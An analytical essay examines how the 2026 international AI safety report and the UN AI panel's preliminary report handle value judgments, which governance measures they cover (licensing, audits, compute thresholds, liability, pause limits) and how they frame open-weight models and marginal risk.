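Suppose four teams have tried and failed, so p is about 6%. A writer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm will tell a minister that the filter works. A colleague who accepts all the same test results but thinks a miss is 99 times as bad will tell the minister that it is unsafe.

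Bengio and colleagues come close to naming the harms of a false alarm and a miss in their "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. They don't say which is worse, so the passage effectively leaves that judgment to the reader. By contrast, the developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 acted on a probability that may have been quite low, which is reasonable only if they thought a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

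### Values in the data

Douglas's main contribution was to show that the same problem comes up earlier, when researchers choose methods and classify data, so an assessment's writers can't escape it by leaving such judgments to whoever ran the tests. Her example is dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Regulators relied on it heavily, and much depended on how many of the female rats had liver tumours.

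Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue at least three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different counts. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists could not readily agree and decided by majority vote. Their lower estimate of the risk led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss more cancers, and one who counts them all as cancers will do the reverse. Too many false alarms lead to excessive regulation, and too many misses leave the public underprotected. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologists which dose each animal received. This did not fully work here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other visible damage, and their slides also had the most borderline growths.

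Larger experiments would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. The study had 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer.

AI testing leaves similar room for judgment. Suppose testers ask a model 100 dangerous questions, and 10 of its answers are clearly harmful while 20 are borderline. The harmful share is 10% if the testers count the borderline answers as harmless and 30% if they count them as harmful. Writers who quote only one figure in an assessment also pass on the testers' judgment about whether it is worse to miss a harmful answer or to flag a harmless one, perhaps without knowing it.

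### Reporting probabilities instead

Following the formula can mean saying that a mitigation works when it probably doesn't. Suppose a filter removes swear words from a children's game, and a false alarm would be three times as bad as a miss because replacing the filter is expensive. Under the formula, the writers should say that the filter fails only if there is at least a 75% chance that children can get round it. If the chance is 60%, they should say that it works. This is a sensible way to decide whether to replace the filter, but the writers would be wrong to use it to decide what to tell people.

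Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputes Rudner's argument. Rudner had shown that if scientists accept hypotheses, they make value judgments. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and leave the decisions to the people who have to act.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Both need to know whether the vaccine is safe, but a mistake would be more serious for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is safe on behalf of both must therefore use a standard of evidence that is wrong for one of them, and even the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist instead gives them the probability that the vaccine is safe, each can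 apply their own threshold.

This fits international assessments well. Their readers govern countries with different hospitals, police forces and technology industries, so they have different values of Cf and Cm. A report that gives a 6% chance that users can break the filter is more useful to all of them than one that states that the filter works.

Rudner had anticipated this response. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 6% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 6%, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admits that the objection is weighty. The filter example shows why. The 6% depended on an assumption that each team had a 50% chance of breaking a breakable filter. If the real chance was 25%, the probability after four failures is about 24%. Someone has to decide whether the assumption is good enough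 to justify publishing the number, and that depends partly on what will happen if the number is wrong.

Jeffrey acknowledges other difficulties with his view. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability and would be hard to put into practice. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability next to them. And many statisticians of his day held that often no probability can be justified. Forecasts of whether people will lose control of future AI systems are obvious candidates for such cases. Even where a probability exists, a minister cannot apply her own values to it if somebody else's are already built in, as with the borderline answers.

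### Saying less

Betz has a better answer to the problem of uncertain numbers. He reads Rudner and Douglas as assuming that advisers must choose between plain claims such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". Betz thinks advisers can nearly always say something weaker. They can report a range, run the analysis under several assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible. They can also make the finding conditional, as in "if you accept this rate of error, the result is as follows".

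The writers could report that four expert teams failed to break the filter, and that the chance it is breakable is about 6% if such teams succeed half the time and about 24% if they succeed a quarter of the time. They would then not have to pick one assumption. They could weaken the statement further by saying only that four teams tried and failed. Betz wants writers to keep hedging until the claim is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns". Policymakers rightly take such claims for granted, even though nobody can prove them beyond all possible doubt.

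Betz takes as a model the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which has a scale of six states of knowledge. At the top, scientists can give a full probability distribution. Lower down they may have only a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of a change, and at the bottom they can say little more than that a process is poorly understood. As Betz reads it, authors who can't agree on a range should move down a step and give an order of magnitude.

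Douglas replied to the general idea in her 2009 book, which Betz quotes. She argued that a statement of uncertainty can itself be inaccurate, and that a scientist who thinks it accurate enough has judged that the remaining errors would not matter much. Betz answers that she underestimates how much scientists can hedge. He seems to be right about the logic, since there is almost always some statement weak enough to be safe.

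Elliott points out in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that heavily hedged claims are of limited use to policymakers, so advisers have to trade usefulness against freedom from values. Deciding how far to hedge also involves values. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that progress in AI up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A forecast this broad is very unlikely to be wrong, and it gives a minister a useful reason not to rely on a single prediction, but she will need more to set next year's budget.

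Others object to the example or to the whole approach. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, John (2015) denies that the climate panel supports Betz's case. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument is flawed, but repairs it for science advisers. She argues that, for practical reasons, they cannot avoid value judgments when communicating their results. Elliott also cites Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown, who think research involves too many such choices for scientists to leave them all to policymakers. They make the same point against the idea of advisers as map-makers.

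According to Elliott, most specialists now think the value-free ideal is untenable, although Matthew Brown, who shares that view, notes that the consensus is not complete. Douglas rejects the ideal in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. But an AI assessment can use Betz's conditional statements without accepting his whole position. They are the same device as conditional neutrality, and Douglas herself recommends them. Writers who use them still make some value judgments, but readers can see more of those judgments and replace them with their own.

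### When the choice is about a topic

Jeffrey and Betz were defending scientists who already have a hypothesis to evaluate. An assessment's writers also have to decide whether to discuss compute thresholds, liability or bans at all.

Jeffrey's reply does not directly apply to choosing which mitigations to describe, because writers can assign a probability to a claim, such as 6% to "users can break this filter", but not to a topic such as "liability". They could instead report the probability of a related hypothesis, such as "strict liability would halve the number of serious incidents". But they would still have to choose which hypotheses to include, and a minister cannot apply her own threshold to a hypothesis they leave out.

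The division of labour in Jeffrey's reply does carry over. He wanted users to make the decisions that depend on their values, and users can also choose topics. Governments could tell an assessment which measures to examine, as they help set the questions for the climate panel. The values would then come from the people accountable for them. But governments may prefer not to ask about measures they dislike, and the governments that set up the UN's AI panel disagreed over whether to have even a limited link with it.

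Betz's reply also partly applies to the choice of mitigations, because the writers can hedge their claims about the list. They can say that it is incomplete and explain how they chose its contents. Bengio and colleagues do this when they call their tables of risk-management practices "not exhaustive" and note that the 2026 edition is narrower than the one before. A reader who sees these warnings will not mistake the list for a complete one, so the selection no longer implies the false claim that made it risky.

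The minister still won't know what is missing. A hedge can weaken a statement the writers make, but it can't supply information about a measure they left out. If the filter's chance of failure is uncertain, a range of 6% to 24% gives her most of what she needs. If the chapter leaves out liability, a note that other options exist would only prompt her to look elsewhere. The writers could also apply Betz's idea of varying the assumptions to the list itself, drawing it up under several standards of importance, such as the number of people affected, the worst possible harm and the strength of the evidence. Options that appear on every version would depend less on any one standard, but the writers would still have to choose the standards, and each extra list would take up pages.

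## Coverage: which mitigations are described and which are left out

The 2026 safety report says that its tables of risk-management practices are not exhaustive. To find out what is missing, a reader has to check the report against a list of measures from another source. The amount of detail given to each measure also matters, because an assessment can steer readers toward some measures by describing them more fully, even if it leaves none out.

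Suppose a minister could require independent audits of AI companies, or require companies to get a licence before they release a model. If the risk assessment she reads omits licensing, she may never consider it. If it has three pages on audits and one line on licensing, she will have heard of both but could defend only audits to her colleagues. If it mentions licensing only in a sentence such as "it is unclear whether licensing would work", she may come to doubt the policy before she knows what it involves.

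In the 2026 report's section on losing control of AI, Bengio and colleagues present one option only as a question. Among the decisions facing governments, they list "whether there should be rules regarding the access and permissions" that AI systems get in different settings, but they do not describe any such rule.

A foreword to the report provides weak evidence that officials notice what gets the most space. In it, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the report highlights model evaluations, dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. AI companies already do all three, and the risk-management chapter describes them at length. But Vaishnaw also adds priorities of his own, such as fair access to computing power and data.

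### Why untried laws look thin

Bengio's team reviewed evidence published before December 2025, and their section on risk-management practices aims to inform readers about "current global approaches". Both choices are sensible, but they favour measures already in use.

Once companies adopt a safety practice, researchers can compare the companies and count the failures. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, for example, and researchers can compare those documents. A licensing bill that hasn't passed has no effects to measure, so a review of published research will cover it less, even if the bill would prevent more accidents. Companies adopted most of the well-studied practices voluntarily, so such a review also gives more space to measures that companies were willing to accept.

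Readers can then mistake a short entry for a negative finding. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that licensing would reduce accidents. If nobody has studied the question, she has no reason to change her estimate. She should lower it only if researchers looked for a benefit and failed to find one. But after reading pages of findings on evaluations and a single line on licensing, she could easily mistake the first case for the second.

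New laws have the same problem at first. Bengio and colleagues briefly describe the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law on "high-impact" AI and California's SB 53, and say it is too early to assess in detail what these laws will achieve. The report's "evidence dilemma" about risks applies to these remedies too, since other governments may have to decide whether to copy the laws before anyone knows whether they work.

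This filter does not explain every choice about what to cover, because the writers do not demand evidence from practice when they describe risks. Loss of control gets eight pages although current systems cannot cause it, and the introduction says that evidence about future risks relies partly on modelling and theory. The chapter also covers untested technical remedies, such as mathematical proofs that a model will meet certain safety conditions, which nobody can yet produce for large models. The section on loss of control mentions research into AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, the approach Bengio's own LawZero is developing.

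So an assessment can include a remedy that no one has shown to work, at least if it is technical. By 2023, legal scholars had also published proposals for licensing AI developers, so there was some literature to review. Reviews of other subjects have included untried remedies too. For example, climate scenarios relied on bioenergy with carbon capture before anyone had built much of it.

The promise not to recommend policy may partly explain this imbalance. If the writers set out the case for and against a licensing law, they could appear to be joining a current political dispute, whereas describing what companies already do looks safer. This is only a guess about their motives, but if it is right, the effort to avoid recommendations has made the report less even-handed, because people who favour new laws find less about their proposals than people who favour voluntary measures.

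### Looking up eight measures

By late 2026, legislatures had passed or were debating laws on model evaluations, published safety frameworks, independent audits, government approval before release, compute thresholds, liability, and limits on the pace of development. Doing nothing was an eighth option.

The table below shows how the risk-management chapter of the 2026 report treats each measure. A measure counts as explained if the chapter describes how it works and gives at least one reason for it and one difficulty with it. It counts as named if the chapter mentions it but leaves out at least one of these, and as absent if the chapter doesn't mention it. The table separates what developers do voluntarily from what a government might require, because an official reading the chapter mainly wants to know what a government can do.

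| Measure | As a developer's practice | As government policy | What the chapter contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | Explained | Named | Several pages on methods and their failures, and a mention of EU guidance |
| Published safety frameworks | Explained | Named | A comparison of twelve companies, and a sentence on SB 53 |
| Independent audits | Named | Absent | A definition, and an argument that outside audits could make up for weak self-governance |
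| Approval before release | Not applicable | Absent | A remark that nobody has an established way to check developers' decisions to accept a risk |
| Compute thresholds | Not applicable | Named | Two sentences and part of a table entry |
| Liability | Not applicable | Explained | A paragraph under a heading that calls its suitability unclear, and a few later mentions |
| Limits on the pace of development | Named | Absent | Three companies' plans to stop development in some circumstances |
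| Doing nothing | Not applicable | Explained | The "evidence dilemma", which covers waiting for evidence |

Some of these labels are debatable. A more generous reader might say the chapter explains audits, for example. But it is hard to find any mention of government approval or a legal limit on pace in it.

Approval before release is the national version of the measure Elizondo asked the UN panel about in July, so both assessments leave it out. Bengio and colleagues come close to describing it when they write that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A licensing authority would be such a mechanism, but they do not mention one.

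Lack of practice does not fully excuse the omission, because China already has something similar. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The chapter describes only voluntary pledges and guidance from China, perhaps because these rules focus heavily on content, including political content.

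The capabilities chapter includes some evidence that approval can cause delays, which it presents as a reason AI spreads slowly. Medical AI systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and the training of doctors. An opponent of licensing could cite this evidence, and a supporter could reply that hospitals have good reasons to be careful, but the risk-management chapter does not discuss the delay.

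The only limits on the pace of AI development that the chapter describes are those companies set for themselves. The frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Magic, a smaller AI developer, all provide for halting development if a model reaches certain levels of danger. Elsewhere, the chapter treats slower development as a possible drawback of safety measures, one that governments may hesitate to accept if rival countries do not adopt the same measures. It never discusses slower development as something a government might want.

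The report's lack of a section on pauses is hard to attribute to Bengio's own preferences. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if they refused. If he had wanted to use the report to promote his opinions, including such a section would have been an obvious way to do it.

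Testing a report whose evidence ends in December 2025 against a list from late 2026 is a little unfair, but neither measure was new. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

The chapter covers liability better. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims can already seek compensation under existing law, and that some experts expect liability to be important in protecting them. They add that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that several parties, from the model's developer to the user, may share responsibility. But a legislature would have to choose between strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, and negligence, under which it pays only if it was careless. The chapter doesn't compare the two, so a minister would learn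 more about the problem than about her options.

The discussion of doing nothing is balanced but incomplete. The "evidence dilemma" covers a government that plans to act once it has better evidence, but it is little help to one that thinks existing law is good enough and wants no new AI law.

The chapter explains evaluations and safety frameworks, which companies already have, much better than most measures that only a government could impose. The main exception is liability, which courts have dealt with for centuries.

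Longer coverage need not make voluntary measures look attractive, because it also leaves more room for criticism, and the chapter includes plenty. Bengio and colleagues report that company frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found uneven compliance. An official could finish the chapter convinced that voluntary frameworks are inadequate and still not know what else to propose. The chapter also omits the possible drawbacks of licensing, such as protecting large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork.

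Limited space does not explain these omissions, although no report can describe everything. The comparison of company frameworks takes up roughly three of the chapter's fifty pages, and shortening it slightly would have made room for a paragraph on licensing and another on pace. The comparison was worth including because it is useful and SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have such frameworks.

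### Compute thresholds

The coverage of compute thresholds shows how much a short entry can leave out. Bengio and colleagues give them two sentences, which mention that some governance approaches use them and raise the familiar problem of the computation a model uses while answering. A table entry elsewhere lists computation among several factors that can determine a risk tier. The chapter gives no figures and no argument in favour of thresholds.

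The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use it, and can change the threshold itself. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers above that threshold have to publish information about new models and report serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework.

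A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation for training a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of California's.

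A threshold lets a developer do this sum in advance. It also exempts most companies, since developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training computation is a reasonable guide to general ability. Researchers have found that a tenfold increase tends to improve performance by a predictable amount across many tasks. These scaling laws have held from small research models to the largest commercial ones.

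One objection to fixed thresholds is that they go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Bengio and colleagues cite research that estimates the improvement at about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. Suppose a model needed 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023, twice the EU's threshold. At threefold a year, a developer could match it in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 / 27, or about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Even at twofold a year, matching it would take only a quarter of the threshold, so the law might not cover a model as capable as those it was written for.

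Meanwhile, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. As more developers pass a fixed threshold, it also covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced. A threshold can therefore become too strict for some models and too lax for others.

Developers can also avoid the need for scale by training a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Training computation is also a poor guide to specialised dangers, because even small software for designing proteins or toxins can be risky.

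Supporters reply that a threshold only decides which developers have to examine their models more closely. If it covers a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests and paperwork. This addresses the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but not that they miss dangerous ones. A law needs another way to cover those, such as the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. The objections are therefore strongest when a government uses a fixed threshold alone.

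Much of this material is already in the 2026 report. The capabilities chapter covers scaling laws, training costs, efficiency and distillation, and has a graph showing that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. But the report does not connect these facts to thresholds. It comes closest in a passage that sounds rather like advice, where it says that regulators "will therefore need to consider frameworks that can adapt" to rapid changes in AI, including in the resources it requires.

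The risk-management chapter's one objection to thresholds, about computation during use, has become more important since the 2025 edition, so it was reasonable to tell governments about it. But the writers also had a reason in favor of thresholds, and a minister who reads only this chapter won't see it.

### The risks that the 2026 edition dropped

The report openly leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which is its largest omission. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics when they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", where they thought the science was thinnest.

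A report that leaves out a risk usually leaves out the remedies for it too. Without a section on bias, there is no natural place to describe tests of whether hiring software treats men and women differently. Leaving out privacy, copyright and environmental impact likewise leaves no natural place for ways to stop models from memorising personal data, licensing deals between AI companies and publishers, or rules that make data centres disclose their energy and water use. Governments and companies already use some of these measures, so the filter that works against untried laws would not have excluded them.

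Excluding a risk can also exclude evidence about how to mitigate the remaining risks. New York City has required employers to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so researchers can see whether companies comply with an audit law and what the auditors find. A government considering mandatory safety audits for advanced AI could learn from this, but the evidence falls outside the report's scope because it concerns bias.

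Some of the dropped topics still appear in other contexts. Energy is discussed as a possible limit on AI's growth. Bengio and colleagues report a projection that AI computation would use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland by 2026, and an estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. They conclude that energy will probably not hold back growth before the end of the decade, but they don't describe how producing this electricity will affect the climate. Discrimination appears in the comparison of company frameworks because the chip maker NVIDIA includes it in its framework.

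The 2026 edition still covers fake sexual images and the effects of AI on jobs, both of which people are already experiencing, so "emerging" does not simply mean "future" either. Fake images arguably count as a frontier risk because image generators have improved so much. But an employer can also use the newest language model to screen applicants, and that model may be biased. Including fake images while leaving out biased screening took some judgment.

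Declaring the scope is honest and helps the reader. A footnote names the four dropped topics, so an official worried about bias knows to look elsewhere, but there is no such pointer for licensing or limits on pace.

Referring readers elsewhere works only if another source covers the topic. When the safety report came out in February 2026, the General Assembly was only just appointing the UN panel's members, and the panel published nothing for another five months.

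### How the UN panel chose its topics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also says that its coverage is selective. Its *Preliminary Report* covers "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks but does not explain how the members decided which ones were pressing. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticized the panel for this a week after the report came out, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

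They argue that the panel emphasizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause much less thoroughly. They add that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not doubt anyone's integrity. They object that readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who was on the panel.

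The panel's table of contents only partly supports this description. Of the eight headline findings, two are about rapidly advancing capabilities and AI agents. Three are about the small number of companies and countries that control AI and the unequal access of everyone else, and another is about human rights. But the longest of the seven domain sections, at about four pages, covers AI science and where it is heading. Headings and page counts are also poor measures of depth, which may be what the critics had in mind.

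But Tucker and colleagues' main point doesn't depend on whether they are right about the balance. Even if the panel chose its topics well, readers can't check the choice without knowing the standard behind it. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method, among other reforms. They are not hostile to the panel itself, since Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

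They also object to how the panel treats existing rules. They think it dwells on how inadequate largely untested frameworks are when it could have built on instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe treaty and China's binding rules on generative AI. They fear that governments will improvise if convinced that existing rules are useless. Their example is a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days.

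The panel's report came out only in July, so it cannot have caused that directive, which illustrates improvisation and not the report's effects. The panel does have a reasonable criticism of the governance instruments already in use, which, according to its executive summary, rarely measure whether they work in practice. But covering such faults can also steer readers, because an assessment can report the known faults of existing measures, while an untried measure has no record of failure and may look better than it should.

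The panel's disclaimer says that mentioning a company's product does not imply UN endorsement, even if the text omits similar products. There is no equivalent warning about policies, although a government is more likely to use the report to choose laws than products.

If the critics are right that existing harms are treated thinly, some of the topics that Bengio's team left to others will get little coverage in either assessment. Environmental impacts, for example, share a three-page section of the panel's report with security and AI's effects on other systems.

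## Framing: how the 2026 report describes open-weight models

An assessment can mention every option a minister might want and still favour one through its wording. Psychologists have measured how much wording can change people's choices, but mostly in students and online volunteers rather than ministers.

### Framing experiments

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, 1981) asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose program A.

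A second group read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time about three quarters chose the gamble. The descriptions differed only in wording, since saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die.

Later studies have confirmed the effect, though it is usually smaller than in the original. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, reports an effect of d = 0.60, which psychologists usually call medium, from the Many Labs project, in which many laboratories repeated well-known experiments. A study of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found h = 0.612. The measure h compares the shares of two groups, p₁ and p₂, that make the same choice:

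h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

If 65% of one group and 35% of the other chose the sure program, the effect size h would be 0.61. In one online sample in *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of people who read about lives saved chose the sure program, compared with 41.0% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected people who had seen the problem before about as much as those who hadn't.

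It is hard to say what this means for an official reading a long report. The volunteers read a few sentences about an invented disease, and nothing depended on their answer. The programs they chose between would also save the same number of people on average, so a small change in wording could be enough to sway them. An official has colleagues to consult, a minister with views on the matter, and usually more than two options.

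The disease problem uses two logically equivalent descriptions. Report writers more often frame an issue by choosing which considerations to emphasise, as when one politician calls aid to the poor a humanitarian duty and another calls it government spending. A reader who responds to emphasis may be responding to real information. The evidence is also weaker for some framings that look more like policy writing. Kühberger cites several meta-analyses of messages that stress either the gains from acting or the losses from not acting, which found very small and mostly insignificant effects.

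The experiments show that wording can change a choice even when the facts stay the same. Wording probably matters most when a reader has no settled opinion and the options look about equally good. A ministry without AI specialists could easily be in that position when it has to decide what to do about open-weight models.

### What the section contains

The 2026 report has a six-page section on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues start its list of benefits with cost. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so others can closely study or build on one only if its developer publishes the weights. Other developers can then adapt the model to a minority language or to writing medical notes. More outsiders can look for flaws, and users can run the model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to another company.

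The report then describes the risks. Users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Any flaw passes into the products that other companies build on the model, and the original developer cannot make those companies install a fix.

The report weighs the benefits of open-weight models against their risks in only one sentence. For models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits "may outweigh the additional risk", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. This is a small concession, because a model that isn't dangerous adds hardly any risk. Governments are more likely to argue about a model that is useful to thousands of laboratories and slightly useful to a terrorist, and the sentence does not cover that case.

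Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the report for the claim that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, without saying that the report limited this claim to models too weak to be dangerous. Their next sentence is about frontier models. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. They do advise developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses certain red lines. But a reader who relies on their summary will think the report favoured open release more than it did.

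### Irreversibility

Bengio and colleagues emphasise most of all that nobody can recall weights after a company has published them. They say so in the summary box, the opening paragraph, a passage with its own heading and the closing discussion, and again in the report's executive summary. They also say that hosting platforms can take copies down, which puts off many casual users.

The 2026 report's point that released weights cannot be recalled is true and important, but the report leaves out the benefit. Nobody can take the weights away from a university or hospital that depends on them, even if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. When the US export-control directive of June 2026 made Anthropic disable two models, customers lost access because the models ran on servers that the company controlled. The directive came after the report, but the danger of depending on a supplier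 was already familiar.

"Nobody can recall the weights" and "nobody can take the weights away" describe the same fact, much as "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome for a group of 600 people. The 2026 report's section on open-weight models includes only the first description of the weights.

There is still a good argument for stressing the danger. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A mistaken release is therefore harder to correct than a mistaken delay. This is a reason to give irreversibility a prominent place, but one more sentence about its benefits would not have weakened the argument.

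### Voluntary measures and legal limits

Companies can adopt all the mitigations in the section without a new law. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Platforms such as Hugging Face can write terms of service that let them remove versions modified for harmful purposes. Developers can also give auditors full access before release, or release the model to larger and larger groups.

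Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Staged release gives a developer several chances to stop before publishing the weights, but none afterward.

Bengio and colleagues mention legal limits on release only by noting that people have asked whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing, or get special exemptions, for example from reporting rules. This is even-handed, since each side gets one example. But a minister who wants either kind of law won't learn what it would contain, who would enforce it or what it would cost. The writers could have described an existing law, since the EU's AI Act already exempts many open models from some documentation duties unless they pose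 systemic risk.

The rest of the report adds little. The chapter on biological risks mentions "a difficult choice" between restricting biological AI tools and supporting their development, but does not elaborate. The open-weight section also cites a 2024 US government report that recommended against immediate restrictions, but cites it only for its method of measuring risk.

*Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives a much clearer example of a restriction. It recommends a tiered system in which developers publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. An assessment could have explained such a system and the objections to it without endorsing it.

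### Ten releases

How dangerous a release looks depends on what people compare it with. One approach that Bengio and colleagues describe is to judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk its release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The alternative is to consider the total risk.

Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of a serious attack carried out with the help of AI. Developers then publish ten open-weight models, one after another, and each adds half a percentage point to that chance.

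| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by this release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 2% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 4th | 3% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 5th | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10th | 6% | 0.5 points | 5 points |

A regulator who blocks only models that add more than one percentage point to the chance of an attack will approve all ten, and that chance will rise sixfold. A regulator who caps the total at 3% will approve four and block the fifth. Both have the same evidence, but the marginal test suits people who favour open release and the cap suits people who want limits.

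The cap would block the fifth model even though it is no more dangerous than the first, because the first four developers have used up the allowance. If all ten models were already public, an eleventh that could do nothing new would add no risk, so blocking it would deprive people of a useful model without making anyone safer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) are among those who recommend the marginal test, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They want analysts to account for existing defences, such as email filters that catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Kapoor and Bommasani both belong to the 2026 report's writing group, which may help explain why the report gives marginal risk such prominence.

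Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, agree that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, partly because nobody can reliably estimate the total chance of a rare catastrophe. But they worry about companies comparing their models with those of competitors. They found at least six companies whose safety frameworks refer to such comparisons, some only implicitly. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

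Even people who agree to use marginal risk can get different answers if they use different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines the pre-AI baseline as a world with no modern AI and the post-AI baseline as a world that already has the most dangerous existing models. The last column of the table uses the pre-AI baseline, and the column before it uses the post-AI baseline. Under the pre-AI baseline, a one-point limit would allow only two of the ten releases. Developers do not consistently say which baseline they use.

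Comparing a model with its rivals can also make a very dangerous one look nearly harmless. To adapt an example from *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suppose three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without the third developer it would still be 96%, so that developer can say it adds only 3.2 percentage points.

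The marginal test and the total need not conflict if regulators count every small increase in risk at its full value. Suppose an attack would cost $100 billion and each of the ten releases raises the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point. Each release then adds an expected $500 million in harm a year. If each also brings $600 million in benefits, approving them one at a time gives the same result as approving them together, with $6 billion in benefits against $5 billion in harm. The two can conflict if a regulator treats half a percentage point as too small to count, or if two models are more dangerous together than apart, which Williams and colleagues think can happen. Even without these problems, some governments will want a cap because they will refuse to accept more than a certain chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits.

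To their credit, Bengio and colleagues warn right after introducing marginal risk that small increases can compound into a large total even if each one looks acceptable. Tse and colleagues repeat this warning and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But the section discusses total risk only as a problem with the marginal test, and doesn't present capping it as an option for governments.

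### "Should not release"

Bengio and colleagues promise to make no specific policy recommendations in the report, but the section's closing discussion, "Challenges for policymakers", contains a sentence that sounds like advice. They write that developers who publish their weights "should not release models without evaluating risks", and they give the prevention of catastrophic harm as the reason. They want these developers to use the existing tests for closed models as well as additional ones, because bad actors can retrain an open model and remove its protections.

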